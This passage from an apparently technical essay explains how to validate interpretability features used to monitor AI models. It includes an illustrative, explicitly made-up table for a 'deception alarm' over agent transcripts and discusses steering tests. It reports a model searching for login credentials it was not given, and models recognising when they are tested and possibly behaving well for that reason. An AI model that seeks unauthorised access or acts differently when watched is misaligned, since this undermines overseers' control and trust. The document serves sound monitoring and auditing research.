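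The autoencoder's units are imperfect test cases. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend training only 4,096 units, which makes single units more likely to mix several features. Even the best design reached an average F1 of only about 0.88 with the matched features. When a metric picks a feature other than the one whose direction is most similar to the unit's, the mismatch may come from the unit rather than the metric.

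Classifiers trained on the correct answers make cleaner test cases. For the 4,096 most common features, they averaged an F1 of 0.974 and an accuracy of 0.9998. Accuracy is again a poor measure, because only about 34 features are active in an average sample, so classifiers that never fired would still average at least 0.992 accuracy.

Training one autoencoder on this benchmark takes only 15–20 minutes on a single high-end graphics processor. But the benchmark contains no text or images, so it can test the choice of metric but not the language model that writes the descriptions or the people who annotate the inputs. It also represents every concept as a single direction, which real networks may not do. Its rarest feature is five times as common as deception in the alarm example, although users can change the probabilities.

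### A short reporting table

The next table shows how an auditor might report the deception alarm. All the numbers are made up.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Label | "deceiving the user" (won 71 of 100 bootstrap runs) |
| Runner-up | "hiding an error" (won 22 runs) |
| Use | alarm, with human review of flagged transcripts |
| Population | all 1,000,000 agent transcripts from one month |
| Threshold | highest activation in the transcript above 8.0, fixed on earlier data |
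| Firing rate | 0.107% |
| Reference standard | two annotators who couldn't see activations; wrong on 4% of inputs with known answers |
| PPV | 13 of 200 flagged transcripts, 6.5% (interval 4–11%) |
| Sensitivity | 70 of 100 known cases, 0.70 (interval 0.60–0.78) |
| Base rate, calculated | about 1 in 10,000 |
| Specificity, calculated | 0.999 |
| Correlation, calculated | 0.21 |
| Near misses | fired on 30 of 200 transcripts with fiction about deception |
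| Second probe set | PPV of 3% on transcripts from another month |
| Baseline | highest correlation among 1,000 random directions: 0.02 |

The report should also give the two-by-two table. For a behavior this rare, the auditor can't fill it in by annotating a random sample, because only about 30 of the 998,930 silent transcripts contain deception. But the base rate follows from three quantities that are easier to measure:

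base rate = PPV × firing rate / sensitivity

The estimated base rate here is 0.065 × 0.00107 / 0.70, or about 1 in 10,000. Given the uncertainty in PPV alone, it could be between 1 in 17,000 and 1 in 6,000. The two annotators should also discuss each apparent case before counting it, because with so few real cases, a 4% error rate could account for many of the 13 positives.

Sensitivity is the least reliable figure in the table because it is measured on known cases. Testers wrote many of these cases or earlier monitoring caught them, so they may be easier to detect than unnoticed deception. If the true sensitivity were 0.35, the base rate would be twice as high and the alarm would miss 65% of cases instead of 30%.

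### Cost, missing concepts and causal tests

Checking millions of features this way would take far too much work, but an audit's conclusions usually depend on a few. The steering experiments on Sonnet 4.5 used ten autoencoder features. For each feature, a person could judge 200 inputs where it fires and 200 where it doesn't. At two minutes per input, this would take about 130 hours in total, which is manageable for a developer about to release a major model.

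Dismissed features also need a check, though a smaller one, because an uninteresting label may be wrong. For Sonnet 4.5, the lists for the four misbehavior tests contained 27 entries with automated labels, so people could have reviewed them all. For longer lists, auditors can review a random sample to put a rough upper limit on the share of dismissed features that represent the concept of interest. If none of 60 sampled features represents it, up to 5% of the dismissed features still could.

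A more serious problem is that the right concept may not be among the candidate labels. An auditor should report "no adequate label" when even the best candidate scores little better than the baseline. If the concept is known in advance, the auditor can train a classifier to detect it from the same activations. If the classifier works well and no labeled feature detects the concept nearly as well, the activations contain the information but the features or labels fail to capture it. This check doesn't help with concepts that nobody thought to look for.

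Some researchers would put causal tests first. An auditor wants to know what a model will do, and a feature can agree perfectly with a concept without affecting the model's behavior. The suppression experiments on Sonnet 4.5 test for that effect directly, and agreement scores can't replace them.

Causal tests don't settle what a feature represents. In one transcript, Mythos Preview was searching for login credentials that it hadn't been given. When Anthropic strengthened a feature labeled "unsafe and risky code", the model often refused to continue because the task was unsafe. Weakening the feature also made the model search less, because it no longer considered searching for credentials and used ordinary methods. Someone who expected a feature for unsafe code to produce more unsafe behavior might have rejected the label after the first experiment and accepted it after the second.

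Steering can also change several things at once. *Tim Hua's Shortform* discusses similar experiments on Claude Opus 4.5, in which suppressing directions related to testing made the model mention tests less often but had little effect on misbehavior. A commenter points out that such steering might also alter other traits, such as the model's willingness to say controversial things. The model might then stop mentioning tests while still recognizing them.

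How much a causal test matters depends on how the feature is used. A feature used as an alarm needs only a reliable association with the concept, so PPV and sensitivity are enough. The claim that Sonnet 4.5 behaved well partly because it recognized a test requires evidence of both association and causation. The feature has to respond to signs of a test and not to fiction or odd formatting in general, and suppressing it has to change behavior more than suppressing random features does.
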